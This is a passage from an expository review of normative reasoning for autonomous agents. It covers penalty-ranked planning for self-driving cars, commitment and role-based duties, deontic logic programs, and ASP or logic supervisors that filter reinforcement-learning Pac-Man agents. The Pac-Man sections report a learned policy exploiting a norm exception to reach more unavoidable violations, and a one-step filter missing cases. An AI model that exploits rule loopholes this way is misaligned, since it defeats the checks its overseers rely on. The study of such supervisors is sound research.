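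After each change of mode, the robot makes a new plan from that point on. It judges its earlier actions by the mode that was in force at the time, as with new laws that don't apply retrospectively. The robot doesn't anticipate changes of mode, so it also has a subgoal for each of the three ores. If its current mode prevents it from collecting them all, it collects as many as it can.

Risky mode is flawed because it treats all violations as equal. In *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, Tummala and Inclezan describe a self-driving car that has several ways of reaching its destination in four moves. In one plan, it passes pedestrians without stopping. In another, it takes a closed road and then drives at 65 mph where the limit is 45. A third plan is the same except that the car keeps to the 45 mph limit. A Risky agent has no reason to prefer any of these plans over the others.

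### A price for each violation

Tummala and Inclezan attach penalty points to the rules of a policy. In their traffic example, the scale initially runs from 1 to 3:

| Violation | Points |
|---|---|
| Breaking the speeding rule by less than 10 mph over the limit | 1 |
| Breaking it by 10 to 19 mph over | 2 |
| Breaking it by 20 mph or more over | 3 |
| Rolling past a stop sign | 2 |
| Entering a closed road, or crossing on red | 3 |
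| Moving when a school bus has stopped | 3 |
| Not stopping for pedestrians | 3 |

The car receives a rule's penalty points at every time step in which it breaks that rule, and an action that breaks two rules adds the points for both. Each stretch of road takes 5 units of time above 55 mph, 10 units from 36 to 55 mph and 15 units at lower speeds, and a stop takes 2 units.

Two weak constraints, one for points and one for time, then rank the plans. In non-emergency mode, the solver minimises points first and uses time to break ties. In emergency mode, it minimises time first. Suppose the car has to get from location 6 to location 10, the road at location 8 is closed to traffic, and a school bus will be standing between locations 14 and 13:

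| Mode | Plan | Points | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 6 to 8 at 45 mph, 8 to 7 at 85, 7 to 9 at 45, 9 to 10 at 85 | 15 | 30 |
| Non-emergency | 6 to 11 at 15 mph, 11 to 12 at 65, 12 to 14 at 15, stop, 14 to 13 at 25, 13 to 10 at 15 | 0 | 67 |

The car gets 3 points for entering the closed road and 3 for each of the four stretches, where it exceeds the limit by 30 to 60 mph, for a total of 15. By the stated figures, driving at 85 mph all the way would take only 20 time units for the same 15 points, so the program presumably restricts the speed on some roads.

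On this scale, failing to stop for pedestrians costs no more than entering a closed road. Tummala and Inclezan therefore raise the penalty for the rules about pedestrians and school buses to, for example, 50 points. This is not enough by itself. Stopping takes 2 time units, and in emergency mode the solver compares time before points, so the car would drive on whatever the penalty. They add an integrity constraint, in which R is a rule, H a number of points and T a time step:

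```
:- add_penalty(R,H,T), high_penalty(H).
```

This constraint rejects every plan with such a violation. If no other plan exists, the program has no stable model and the car has no plan, as with the fixed limits on lunch and hospital. For cases like the trolley problem, in which every option harms someone, Tummala and Inclezan say the designer can replace the constraint with a weak constraint at level 3, above both time and ordinary points. The car then commits as few of these violations as possible.

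### Two experiments

Tummala and Inclezan compared their planner with Harders and Inclezan's in two settings, running every scenario ten times on the same computer. In the first setting, an agent must cross a nine-room building where some rooms are locked, on fire or contaminated. Its rules include using a key before a badge and staying out of burning rooms unless it has protective equipment. In all 14 scenarios, the two planners found plans of the same length, but the new one took less than half a second and the old one took between 2 and 4 seconds. Tummala and Inclezan attribute the difference in speed to the percentages that the old planner has to calculate.

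The second setting was the traffic example, with 13 scenarios, and there the new planner was slower:

| Planner | Six possible speeds (10 scenarios) | Eleven possible speeds (3 scenarios) |
|---|---|---|
| Harders and Inclezan | 0.6–1.8 seconds | 0.6–1.2 seconds |
| Tummala and Inclezan, first version | 3.6–5.5 seconds | 12.6–18.6 seconds |
| Tummala and Inclezan, improved version | 2.6–3.4 seconds | 4.5–6.0 seconds |

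The old planner is quick because it counts only the number of steps and doesn't search for a good speed, so its Normal agent may drive at 5 mph where the limit is 25. The improved version of the new planner saves time by ignoring rules about actions the car can't take at that moment, such as stopping at a place where it isn't.

In six of the 13 scenarios, the old Risky agent had a shorter plan than the new emergency agent, because the new agent stops for pedestrians and school buses. This protection is narrow. In one of these scenarios, pedestrians are crossing at location 5, and the speed limit on the road leading there is 25 mph. The emergency agent breaks no rule about pedestrians when it drives towards them at 85 mph, stops, lets them cross and drives on at 45 mph.

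The experiments show that the planner can choose a plan according to its penalties within a few seconds on a small map. The quality of its plans depends on those penalties, which Tummala and Inclezan chose for illustration and would leave to experts in ethics and traffic regulation.

### Explaining a choice

Because the program records which rule each penalty comes from, an agent can also explain its choices. In *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, Merhout and Inclezan (2026) do this for a program that draws up a hospital's nursing rota under twenty policies, mostly about nurses' preferences. Ignoring a preference adds 3 penalty points. An understaffed shift adds 5 points plus the number of missing nurses, so the penalty is 7 if a night shift that needs three nurses has only one.

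The method relies on the idea that a question like "Why does Zelda have 3 February off?" really means "Why does she have it off, rather than working?" The program answers it in three steps:

1. Add a constraint that rules out what happened, here `:- assigned(zelda, 34, weekly_day_off).` (3 February is day 34 of the year).
2. Solve the problem again.
3. Report the penalties in the new solution as the reasons for the original choice.

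The new rota has a penalty of 3 because Zelda wants her days off to start on a Saturday, and 3 February is a Saturday. The program translates this into an English sentence.

The second example is less convincing. A user asks why Howard isn't on the day shift on 8 February. With Howard on that shift, the solver can't finish its search, so the program stops it after five seconds without a new solution and uses the last schedule it found. In that schedule, a nurse called Yanni has to work a night shift instead of her preferred day shift. According to the explanation, all possible schedules would violate some policy, but an unfinished search can't establish this. An added note covers the possibility that other schedules violate different policies, but not the possibility that one violates none.

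Merhout and Inclezan showed both explanations to 12 people. Each explanation made sense straight away to nine of them. Five wanted more information about Howard's case, and one suggested replacing the note with all the reasons for the decision. The survey was small and didn't compare these explanations with any other kind, so it shows only that most readers could follow the text.

### What a penalty number means

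When penalties are on the same level, the agent adds them up, so many small violations can outweigh one large one. If passing a stopped school bus carries a penalty of 50 points and entering a closed road carries 3, then without the integrity constraint, a non-emergency agent would pass the bus to avoid 17 violations of 3 points each, which total 51.

The rate also depends on details unrelated to ethics. The car receives penalty points at each time step, so speeding along a road adds 3 points if the map shows it as one stretch and 12 if the map divides it into four. The scale for speeding also stops at 20 mph over the limit, so a car already going that fast can speed up without further penalty, and an agent in a hurry has every reason to do so.

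Alechina and colleagues assume that an agent can say which of two sanctions is worse, but not how many workshop reviews equal one conference review. Tummala and Inclezan's refinement also avoids setting an exchange rate for injuries, by taking them out of the sum. With the integrity constraint, the figure of 50 only marks certain rules, so 4 or 5,000 would work equally well. With the weak constraint at level 3, the figure is used only to count violations. A crossing with ten people on it adds as many points as a crossing with one, because the rule records only whether pedestrians are crossing.

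Separate levels work only if the designer puts every serious harm on the right one. Driving at 85 mph where the limit is 25 can kill someone, but it counts as an ordinary 3-point violation because the rule is about speed. Tummala and Inclezan mention that an agent may have to break rules in rescue operations, where somebody's life may depend on the car arriving soon. The program represents that person only as time units, on a lower level than the pedestrians. Stopping for 2 time units is clearly right, but a long detour to avoid a small risk might not be. To compare the options, the designer would need to know how likely each is to injure someone, which neither the points nor the time units measure.

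## What changes when several agents are bound?

An agent that breaks a promise to meet a friend for lunch owes the friend an apology, but the statement O(lunch) doesn't identify the friend, so it can't specify who may release the agent from the promise or who should get the apology. A program that covers only one agent also can't represent a duty passing to another, as when one parent takes a sick child to the doctor so that the other doesn't have to. When agents belong to different companies, an institution such as an online marketplace usually can't read their programs, so it has to judge them by what they do.

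### Commitments between two parties

In *Coco*, Ajmeri, Jiang and colleagues replace plain obligations with commitments. A commitment specifies a debtor, a creditor, the result the debtor owes the creditor, the condition that brings the commitment into force and a time limit. The designer writes general commitments, and the program derives specific ones from them when particular people fill the roles and the condition comes true.

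In the main example, a child called Alice falls ill at time 10, and her guardian Bob is due at work at time 11. Bob has two commitments:

| Creditor | Comes into force | Bob must | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | at 10, when she falls ill | take her to her doctor | 3 |
| Steve, his employer | at 11, a working hour | be at work | 0 |

Two commitments conflict if both are in force and their results can't both hold. Bob can't be in two places at 11, so these two conflict. The designer resolves the conflict with a dominance rule, under which a guardian's commitment to a child dominates the same person's commitment to an employer. The program then works out which commitments are dominated:

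```
dominated(C1,T) :- in_force(C1,T), in_force(C2,T),
                   conflicting(C1,C2,T), dominates(C2,C1,T),
                   not dominated(C2,T).
```

A debtor violates a commitment only if the time limit passes without the result and the commitment isn't dominated at that moment. Bob's two options therefore turn out as follows:

| At 11, Bob | Commitment to Alice | Commitment to Steve |
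|---|---|---|
| takes Alice to the doctor | satisfied at 11 | dominated, so not violated |
| goes to work | violated at 13 | satisfied at 11 |

Only the first option complies with the commitments as a whole. That option leaves no broken duty to Steve, so Coco in effect cancels the losing duty, even though Coco records whom Bob owed it to.

The conflict test checks a single moment and ignores any time to spare. If Bob's shift ended at 12, he could finish work and still get Alice to the doctor by 13, but Coco would still find a conflict at 11 and excuse him from work.

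In a second scenario, Bob's wife Amy is also responsible for Alice and has the day off. Another dominance rule puts the commitment of an available guardian above that of an unavailable one. The solver now reasons as follows:

1. Amy is available and Bob isn't, so her commitment to Alice dominates his.
2. Bob's commitment to Alice is dominated, so it can no longer override his commitment to Steve.
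3. Amy's commitment doesn't conflict with Bob being at work.

Amy takes Alice to the doctor and Bob goes to work. In AOPL, a cancelled rule can still cancel others, but the last line of the rule above prevents this.

The scenario depends on a conflict between Amy's commitment and Bob's, but nothing stops both parents from taking Alice, so there is no conflict by the definition above. Under the rule that Ajmeri and colleagues print, the two commitments do conflict, because the rule only checks whether exactly one of the two results holds. But Bob's commitments to pay the rent and feed the cat would then also conflict whenever he had done only one of them. It would be safer for the designer to state that one parent is enough.

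If neither parent is available, the commitment of the parent closer to Alice dominates. The printed rule uses "at most as far away", so if the parents are equally far from her, each commitment dominates the other. This breaks the requirement that dominance be a strict partial order, and the program has two stable models, one for each parent. If Bob and Amy each ran the program and picked different models, both or neither might set off.

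### When the ranking is complete

Coco combines the two approaches to conflicting duties, maximal sets and preferences. It selects a set of commitments, maximal under inclusion, in which no two conflict and none is dominated. The set is saturated if it contains every commitment in force that isn't dominated, which means the dominance rules resolve every conflict.

Ajmeri and colleagues prove that a saturated set exists exactly when the program has at least one stable model and all its stable models give the same set of commitments. The solver can therefore detect a missing preference. If nobody has ranked two conflicting commitments, Coco produces both options, as IMPACT's weak status sets do, but in Coco the disagreement means that the dominance rules are incomplete.

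The definition behind this theorem doesn't quite match the program. It excludes a commitment if any conflicting commitment in force ranks above it, even if the higher-ranked commitment is itself dominated. Read literally, the definition excludes Bob's commitment to Steve in the scenario with Amy, but the program keeps it.

Partial rankings can also waste capacity. Suppose the designer of the earlier agent with three requests has ranked r1 above r2 but hasn't ranked r3. Since r1 dominates r2, the candidates are {r1} and {r3}. An agent that chooses {r3} leaves r2 unserved, even though it isn't serving r1 and could serve both r2 and r3. Under IMPACT's definition, {r3} would not be maximal.

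The evidence for Coco consists of the family scenarios and three theorems. Ajmeri and colleagues give no timings and no tests with larger sets of commitments. Their second theorem is that finding a saturated set takes as much computation as finding the program's stable models. They call this tractable, although finding stable models is NP-hard in general. The third theorem concerns whether the agents can reach a desirable state without incurring sanctions, and whether they can reach an undesirable one in the same way. Once there is a saturated set, an existing method solves both problems using a polynomial amount of memory.

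### Duties that come with a role

Coco's general commitments already refer to roles such as guardian and employee. Sadri, Stathis and Toni, in *Normative KGP Agents*, look at roles from the point of view of the agent that holds one. KGP stands for Knowledge, Goals and Plan, the three main parts of the agent. An authorised agent can assign a role, for example by making someone a traffic warden in Chelsea from 9 to 17, and the duties then come from rules about the role. In simplified form, two of these rules are:

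```
obliged(X, fine(Car), T+1) :- role(X, warden(Area,From,To)),
                              sees_parked(X, Car, Area, T),
                              From < T, T < To.
prohibited(X, park(Car,Area), 10 < T < 17) :- role(X, driver(Car)),
                              working_day, in(Area, city_centre).
```

When a warden's role ends, the duty to issue fines ends with it, and nobody has to rewrite the rules for a successor.

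The first rule can require a warden to fine a driver who has complied with the second, because it doesn't check whether the car is parked illegally. Neither agent could find this problem in its own duties alone. A driver who parks in the city centre at exactly 10 complies with the second rule, which covers only later times, but a warden who has been on duty there since 9 and sees the car at 10 has to fine the driver.

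Like an N-2APL agent, a KGP agent uses priorities to choose between its duties and its personal goals. In one example, John has £600 and plans to buy a computer for £500 when he gets a £150 parking fine. He can't afford both. The outcome depends on the type of agent:

| Type | Priority | What John does |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | duties before personal goals | pays the fine and looks for a cheaper upgrade, such as a new hard disk |
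| Selfish | personal goals before duties | buys the computer |
| Irresponsible | no rules about duties at all | buys the computer |

The selfish and irresponsible types differ when there is no conflict. If John had £700, the selfish agent would buy the computer and pay the fine, while the irresponsible one would still ignore the fine.

If the rules make an action both obligatory and forbidden at once, the agent can't compute a new set of duties, so it keeps the old one. This lets it keep working, unlike an IMPACT agent, but it misses any unrelated duty that arises in the meantime, such as paying a second fine.

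These priorities resolve conflicts only within one agent. In another example, John wants to plant a large tree that would block his neighbour's view, which a social norm forbids. The neighbour doesn't appear in the rule, so the program can't represent her telling John she doesn't mind. Sadri and colleagues mention that a richer notation could express a duty towards another agent, but they leave this outside their model.

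### Expectations about other agents

The European research project SOCS takes the view of an outside observer. As Alberti, Gavanelli and colleagues explain in *Mapping Deontic Operators to Abductive Expectations*, the rules of a SOCS society refer only to events that others can observe. From the events so far, the program derives expectations about what agents will or won't do, and these correspond to the usual deontic statements:

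| Deontic statement | Expectation |
|---|---|
| a is obligatory | E(a): a should happen |
| a is forbidden | EN(a): a should not happen |
| a is permitted | ¬EN(a) |
| leaving a undone is permitted | ¬E(a) |

For example, a marketplace may require buyers to answer every offer within a certain time. With H for an event that has happened, the rule is:

H(offer, T0) → (E(accept, T1) ∧ T1 ≤ T0 + τ) ∨ (E(refuse, T1) ∧ T1 ≤ T0 + τ)

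Suppose τ is 10 and a seller offers a scooter for 1,500 at time 0. The buyer must then accept or refuse by time 10. A refusal at time 6 satisfies the rule. While events are still coming in, a missing reply does not establish a violation. Once the record is closed, any event missing from it counts as not having happened, so a buyer who never replied has violated the rule.

E(a) and EN(a) can't both hold, which is the counterpart of axiom D. The observer can't rely on regimentation, because it would then conclude from the buyer's duty to reply that the buyer had replied. It therefore derives the expectations first and then compares them with the recorded events. Alberti and colleagues contrast this with IMPACT, whose programs determine what a single agent does, whereas a society's rules can't control its autonomous members.

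This makes SOCS suitable for agents whose programs nobody else can read, but it doesn't resolve conflicts. If one rule creates an expectation that Bob will be at work at 11 and another that he will be at the doctor's, both expectations can hold at once because they concern different events, but Bob will violate one of them whatever he does. The program will report the violation, but it has no ranking of expectations that could excuse it. Alberti and colleagues left the management of violations, including keeping their number low, for future work.

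### One rulebook for everyone

An institution can also publish its norms as a program. *Specifying and reasoning about normative systems in deontic logic programming* (Gonçalves and Alferes, 2012) proposes deontic logic programs for this purpose. Agents can consult the program to learn their duties, and the institution that monitors them can use the same program to apply sanctions and rewards.

In a deontic logic program, whole formulas of standard deontic logic can take the place of basic statements. Here is a small program for a marketplace:

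```
O(deliver ∨ refund) :- paid.
O(¬deliver) :- recalled.
fine :- O(refund), not refund.
```

A seller who has received payment must deliver the goods or refund the buyer. If the manufacturer has recalled the goods, the seller must not deliver them. A seller who must give a refund and hasn't done so gets a fine.

Suppose the buyer has paid, the manufacturer has recalled the goods and the seller does nothing. An ordinary ASP solver treats the three formulas with O as unrelated names, so it does not derive O(refund), and the seller is not fined. In standard deontic logic, O(refund) follows from the first two formulas. A stable model of a deontic logic program must include everything that follows from its formulas in that logic, so it contains O(refund) and the fine.

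This doesn't require a new solver. Gonçalves and Alferes (2013), in *Deontic Logic Programs*, translate such a program into an ordinary one by adding a rule for each relevant inference, in this case:

```
O(refund) :- O(deliver ∨ refund), O(¬deliver).
```

A reasoner for deontic logic finds these inferences, and an ASP solver does the remaining reasoning. In general, the number of extra rules can grow exponentially. It grows at most with the square of the number of original rules if O applies only to basic statements and their negations. The duty to deliver or refund is too complex to meet this restriction.

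In *Decidability and implementation of parametrized logic programs*, Gonçalves and Alferes prove that the method always gives an answer after a finite number of steps if the underlying logic is decidable. The main step is to show that formulas from the program itself generate every stable model, so a finite program has only finitely many stable models.

Standard deontic logic also brings back deontic explosion. Suppose a contract with one buyer adds O(deliver), and the manufacturer then recalls the goods, which adds O(¬deliver). From these two obligations, every formula in the program follows, including fines for sellers not involved in the contract. One overlooked conflict can therefore affect every agent under a shared rulebook. The designer can avoid this with default negation, for example by making the duty to deliver depend on `not recalled`, but only if they foresee the conflict.

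An institution that wants to shorten its rulebook needs to know whether the new version is equivalent to the old one. It isn't enough to compare their stable models. Take these two one-rule programs:

```
fine :- not refund.
```

```
fine.
```

Both programs have the single stable model {fine}. But if the seller gives a refund, so we add `refund.` to each, only the second program still derives `fine`.

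Comparing the rules in classical logic isn't enough either. "Lunch if not hospital" and "hospital if not lunch" both mean "lunch or hospital" in classical logic, but the first has the stable model {lunch} and the second {hospital}. Gonçalves and Alferes define equivalence for normative systems and a logic for testing it, by checking whether two programs are equivalent in that logic. They only outline this test. *Equivalence of defeasible normative systems* (Alferes, Gonçalves and Leite, 2013) is a longer paper on the subject.

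### Norms that depend on beliefs

Agents that share a rulebook can still disagree about which norms apply, because they have different information. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) lets norms depend on agents' beliefs ("doxastic" means "about belief"). For example, a car might have to keep left if it believes there is a cyclist on its right or, more cautiously, if it can't rule one out. A norm can also depend on what one agent believes about another's beliefs, such as whether the cyclist has noticed the car.

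Each norm has a weight, and the agent chooses the decision with the lowest total weight of violated norms. The objective total is based on the facts, while the subjective total is based on the agent's beliefs and assumes the worst case where those beliefs leave something open.

Suppose an emergency vehicle is approaching from behind. One norm, with weight 1, requires the car to move right if there is an emergency vehicle. Another, with weight 2, forbids moving right if there is a cyclist there. The car knows about the emergency vehicle but not whether there is a cyclist:

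| Calculated from | Cost of moving right | Cost of staying | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| the facts, no cyclist | 0 | 1 | move right |
| the facts, cyclist present | 2 | 1 | stay |
| the car's beliefs | 2 | 1 | stay |

If there is no cyclist, the two methods recommend different decisions. Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the costs agree for every decision if the problem meets three conditions:

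- It is decision-sound: there is at least one decision to choose from, and every available decision is compatible with the facts and the agent's beliefs.
- It is local: the conditions of the norms refer only to the agent's own beliefs. The agent also has a definite belief about whether each norm exists, and about whatever the norm requires or forbids, unless these are its own decisions.
- It is truthful: everything the agent believes about matters outside its control is correct.

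The example isn't local because its norms refer directly to the emergency vehicle and the cyclist. We can make it local by rewriting the norms to refer to the car's beliefs. The car must move right if it believes there is an emergency vehicle and has ruled out a cyclist, and it must not move right if it can't rule one out. Suppose both norms have weight 1. The car still doesn't know whether there is a cyclist, so moving right has a penalty of 1 and staying has a penalty of 0, whether we judge by the car's beliefs or by the facts.

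The two methods now agree because the norms have changed, not because the car knows more. If there is no cyclist, the car still blocks the emergency vehicle, but this no longer counts as a violation. A car that never checks for cyclists would never have to make way, which resembles the case of the earthquake agent that never tests the water.

A false belief can be worse. Suppose the car wrongly believes that there is no cyclist. The rewritten norms then require it to move right, and this has zero cost even when we calculate from the facts, because the norms depend only on what the car believes. The theorem doesn't cover this case, which isn't truthful, but the two costs still agree, so their agreement does not show that a decision is safe.

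Locality also makes the problem easier to solve, because the agent's beliefs and decision together determine which norms it violates. Engesser and Ciabattoni translate every decision-sound, local problem into weighted partial MaxSAT in polynomial time. A weighted partial MaxSAT problem has hard clauses, which every solution must satisfy, and weighted soft clauses. The solver minimizes the total weight of violated soft clauses, much as ASP does with weak constraints on a single level.

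The translation works as follows:

1. Use one variable for each decision. Here r means that the car moves right.
2. For each norm, add a variable z that is true exactly when the agent violates the norm. The car hasn't ruled out a cyclist, so it can't violate the duty to move right, and z1 is always false. It violates the prohibition if it moves right, so z2 is true exactly when r is.
3. Add the soft clauses "not z1" and "not z2", each with the weight of its norm.

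A solution with r false satisfies both soft clauses, whereas one with r true violates the second and incurs a penalty of 1, so the car stays where it is. The solver finds the best decision according to the agent's beliefs, and if the problem is also truthful, this is also the best decision according to the facts. MaxSAT is NP-hard, so large problems may take a long time. Engesser and Ciabattoni have yet to implement the translation and measure how it scales.

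### Two robots and one lift

Although all five approaches deal with agents in a society, only Coco ranks the duties of different agents. Suppose two delivery robots each have a duty to take the same lift at 9, and it has room for only one. The table compares this case with that of a single robot that has two conflicting duties:

| Approach | One robot, two conflicting duties | Two robots, one lift |
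|---|---|---|
| Coco | resolved if a dominance rule ranks the duties | resolved if a dominance rule ranks the duties |
| Normative KGP agents | resolved by the robot's own priorities | not resolved: each robot uses its own priorities |
| SOCS | not resolved: the observer reports a violation | not resolved: the observer reports a violation |
| Deontic logic programs | resolved only if the designer wrote an exception | resolved only if the designer wrote an exception |
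| Belief-dependent norms | resolved by the weights | not resolved: only one robot makes a decision |

In the last row, the method treats the other robot's behaviour as fixed. Engesser and Ciabattoni leave simultaneous decisions for future work. If each robot believes the other will take the lift at 9, and a collision has a higher weight than a late delivery, both robots wait. A dominance rule that puts urgent deliveries first would prevent this, as long as one delivery is more urgent and both robots know which.

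## Do these methods keep a learning agent within its rules?

The agents described so far mostly choose their actions by reasoning from rules. Many others learn their behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which they try actions, receive rewards and penalties, and gradually form a policy that determines what they do in each situation. In Q-learning, a common version, the agent estimates the long-term reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate.

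Training a learning agent with penalties for breaking norms doesn't guarantee that it complies. Nobody can tell from the learned policy what the norms are, and the agent has to train again whenever a norm changes. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) instead leaves the policy alone and adds a separate program that filters the agent's moves.

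### A filter for moves

The supervisor does the following at every step:

1. It receives the agent's current situation and the list of available actions.
2. A theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic, which handles rules with exceptions, works out which of these actions the norms forbid.
3. The supervisor removes the forbidden actions, and the agent picks the one with the highest estimate from the rest.
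4. If no action is left, the supervisor scores each one by the number of norms it complies with minus the number it violates. The agent then chooses among those with the highest score, and the supervisor saves a report of the situation.

The test was the arcade game Pac-Man, on a grid of 20 by 11 cells with 97 food pellets and two ghosts that move at random. Pac-Man gains 10 points per pellet and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 1 point per time step and 500 if a ghost catches it. Eating either of two power pellets makes the ghosts "scared" for a while, and Pac-Man can then eat them for 200 points each. The "vegan" norm forbids eating either ghost, and the "vegetarian" norm forbids eating only the blue one. Without a supervisor, an agent that had learned to hunt scared ghosts ate 1.7 per game.

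Hatschka and colleagues later replaced the theorem prover with an ASP program that uses their weak constraints, and kept the rest of the software.

### From outcomes to moves

"Don't eat ghosts" prohibits an outcome, but Pac-Man can only go north, south, east or west, or stop. Whether a move ends with him eating a ghost also depends on where the ghost goes. Neither supervisor can work out from the norm alone which moves could break it, so in both cases the designers wrote rules that ban any move that could lead to eating a ghost.

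In the ASP version, the bans depend on where the scared ghost is:

| Position of the scared ghost | Banned action | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Right next to Pac-Man | moving towards it | 4 |
| Right next to Pac-Man | stopping | 2 |
| Two cells away on the same path | moving towards it | 3 |
| Around a corner | moving towards the corner | 3 |

Hatschka needed 32 weak constraints to cover every direction for one ghost, and the vegan norm requires another 32 for the other ghost. The solver's Java version could not subtract coordinates, apparently because of a bug, so the program that ran got the distances from the game software. This reduced the total for both ghosts to 17. Hatschka considers the size of such programs the method's biggest weakness.

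An integrity constraint prevents the program from banning all five actions at once, so if Pac-Man is stuck, the levels determine the least bad move. That move is usually to stop, in case the ghost goes elsewhere.

### The results over 1,000 games

Hatschka and colleagues trained the agent on 250 games and tested it on 1,000. They compared their results with published figures for the older supervisor, some of which also appear in Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*. The table adds a longer vegetarian test from that paper, which the comparison left out:

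| Norm | Supervisor | Test games | Won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game (blue / orange) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | defeasible logic | 1,000 | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 / 0.020 |
| Vegan | ASP | 1,000 | 91.2% | 1,217 | 0.013 / 0.018 |
| Vegetarian | defeasible logic | 100 | 94% | 1,414 | 0.01 / 0.79 |
| Vegetarian | defeasible logic | 1,000 | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.00 / 0.79 |
| Vegetarian | ASP | 1,000 | 90.6% | 1,366 | 0.001 / 0.788 |

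Both supervisors prevent nearly all violations, but the evidence that one is better than the other is weak. For the vegan norm, the difference is 5 wins in 1,000 games, and two runs of the same supervisor could easily differ by more. The agent ate 31 ghosts in total under the ASP supervisor and 43 under the older one, which could also be chance. If the difference is real, it may come from the more detailed bans in the ASP version rather than from ASP itself, since the older rules don't treat stopping as less bad than moving towards a ghost.

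For the vegetarian norm, Hatschka and colleagues concluded from the 100-game trial that Pac-Man ate far fewer blue ghosts under their ASP supervisor than under the older one, but won less often. They suggested that Pac-Man would rather lose a game than eat the blue ghost. Neither difference appears in the 1,000-game test, where Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts under the older supervisor and one under the ASP version, and won about as often with either.

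Hatschka and colleagues also report that the ASP supervisor took 6.7 seconds on average for the vegan norm, compared with 10.1 seconds for the older supervisor. They name a single laptop, a Lenovo Y50-70, for both times, so they seem to have rerun the older supervisor to time it, although its game results come from tests on a different laptop.

The times are presumably per game, and most of the difference between them probably comes from the surrounding software, so they don't show that ASP reasons faster. In the 2022 tests, the theorem prover took an average of 1.1 milliseconds per query. Judging by the scores, a won game lasts fewer than 200 moves, so the prover would need only about 0.2 seconds per game. The surrounding software must account for most of the ten seconds.

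### An exception and a duty to stop

Neither norm requires any ranking of duties, so Hatschka and colleagues added a set called "weak vegan":

- O1: Pac-Man must not eat the blue ghost.
- O2: Pac-Man must not eat the orange ghost, unless it has already eaten a ghost.
- O3: After eating a ghost, Pac-Man must stop for one move.

O1 can conflict with O2 when Pac-Man is stuck between the two ghosts, and with O3 when stopping would let the blue ghost run into Pac-Man. O2 and O3 can't conflict, because the exception to O2 applies as soon as Pac-Man has eaten a ghost. O1 matters most in both conflicts, so it goes on level 3 and the others go on level 2.

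Pac-Man won 89.9% of 1,000 games under these norms. It ate 2 blue ghosts, down from 13 under the vegan norm, and 43 orange ghosts, up from 18. The exception permits Pac-Man to eat some of the extra orange ghosts. We would expect the fall in blue ghosts if Pac-Man now eats the orange ghost whenever it has to eat one of the two, and this fall is better evidence for the method than the small differences in winning rates.

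### Why Pac-Man still eats ghosts

Neufeld and colleagues used the supervisor's reports to find out what had gone wrong. They proved that the vegan norm leaves Pac-Man without a permitted move in only two situations: when he is between two scared ghosts in a passage or corner, and when he is in a dead end with a scared ghost at the exit. The dead-end situation occurred only once in two thousand games.

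The supervisor also can't recognise the case where Pac-Man and a ghost enter a power pellet's cell together. The game makes the ghost scared before it determines who eats whom. The ghost wasn't scared when the supervisor checked Pac-Man's move, so no norm forbade the move.

One remedy is to keep Pac-Man away from such places. In one variant, Neufeld and colleagues banned it from the cells with power pellets, so the ghosts never became scared. Pac-Man then ate no ghosts, but it won only 13.9% of its games, even though it can win without the power pellets. The extra bans created more places where it could get trapped. The learned policy also didn't take the bans into account, so it kept ranking the same forbidden move highest, and the next best option was sometimes to stand still until a ghost arrived.

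A policy can also learn to take advantage of the norms. In another variant, Pac-Man was allowed to eat any ghost once it had eaten one. It broke the norm 55 times in 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts in total. Neufeld and colleagues explain that the rewards for eating permitted ghosts led the agent into more situations where it couldn't avoid eating the first one. The 55 violations aren't far above the 43 ghosts eaten under the plain vegan norm, so chance may account for some of the increase. Still, a filter that checks one move at a time can't stop an agent from entering a situation where it can't avoid a violation.

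### Planning several moves ahead

Adam and Eiter (2025), in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the filter with a planner. Before each move, an ASP program generates possible sequences of the agent's next k moves and checks each against everything the ghosts might do in that time. It penalises possible violations most heavily and otherwise prefers moves the policy rates highly. Adam and Eiter describe the older supervisor as the special case where k is 1.

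They ran each Pac-Man test 1,000 times. These are the results for the vegan norm when the planner considers everything within five cells of Pac-Man:

| Maze | Moves planned | Ghosts eaten per game | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 by 11, two ghosts | no planner | 1.65 | 92% |
| 20 by 11, two ghosts | 1 | 0.02 | 91% |
| 20 by 11, two ghosts | 6 | 0.02 | 95% |
| 28 by 27, four ghosts | no planner | 2.28 | 81% |
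| 28 by 27, four ghosts | 1 | 0.09 | 78% |
| 28 by 27, four ghosts | 6 | 0.03 | 88% |

In the small maze, planning further ahead doesn't save more ghosts, but Pac-Man wins more often. In the large maze, it improves both results. The planner took at most 54 milliseconds per move on average.

Planning takes much longer when more things can move. In another game, an agent crosses a grid of 100 by 100 cells without stepping on plants or frogs. With 250 of each, the unsupervised agent killed 6.8 per game. Planning one move ahead reduced this to 3.0, and planning six moves ahead reduced it to 1.7, but the time per move rose from 0.4 to 6.5 seconds. Limiting the planner to the area within three cells of the agent cut the time per move to 1.4 seconds when planning six moves ahead, with similar results.

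Adam and Eiter also tested the planner on a simulated network router that stores copies of popular content. One norm required it to remove news items after 10 time steps, and another required it to keep government content for at least 20. In the scenario with the most violations, the number fell from 2,451 to 128, although the router answered 7 requests from its store instead of 10. In another scenario, 88 of 95 violations involving government content remained because there was more of it than the router could store.

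Schmitt (2025), in *Deontic Challenges Combined with ASP Planning*, likewise combines reinforcement learning with ASP, in an extended version of the grid game FrozenLake.

### Training with the norms

Another way to stop a policy from proposing forbidden moves is to include the norms in its training. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) did this with the original supervisor, in a miniature Pac-Man game with one ghost on a 5-by-3 grid.

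A related method, normative restraining bolts, penalises violations during training and can handle exceptions and contrary-to-duty obligations. According to AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025), it has three drawbacks: designers must find suitable penalties by trial and error, the agent must retrain when the norms change, and the best policy is not guaranteed to break as few norms as possible. A newer version, ordered normative restraining bolts, addresses these limitations by treating each norm as a separate objective.

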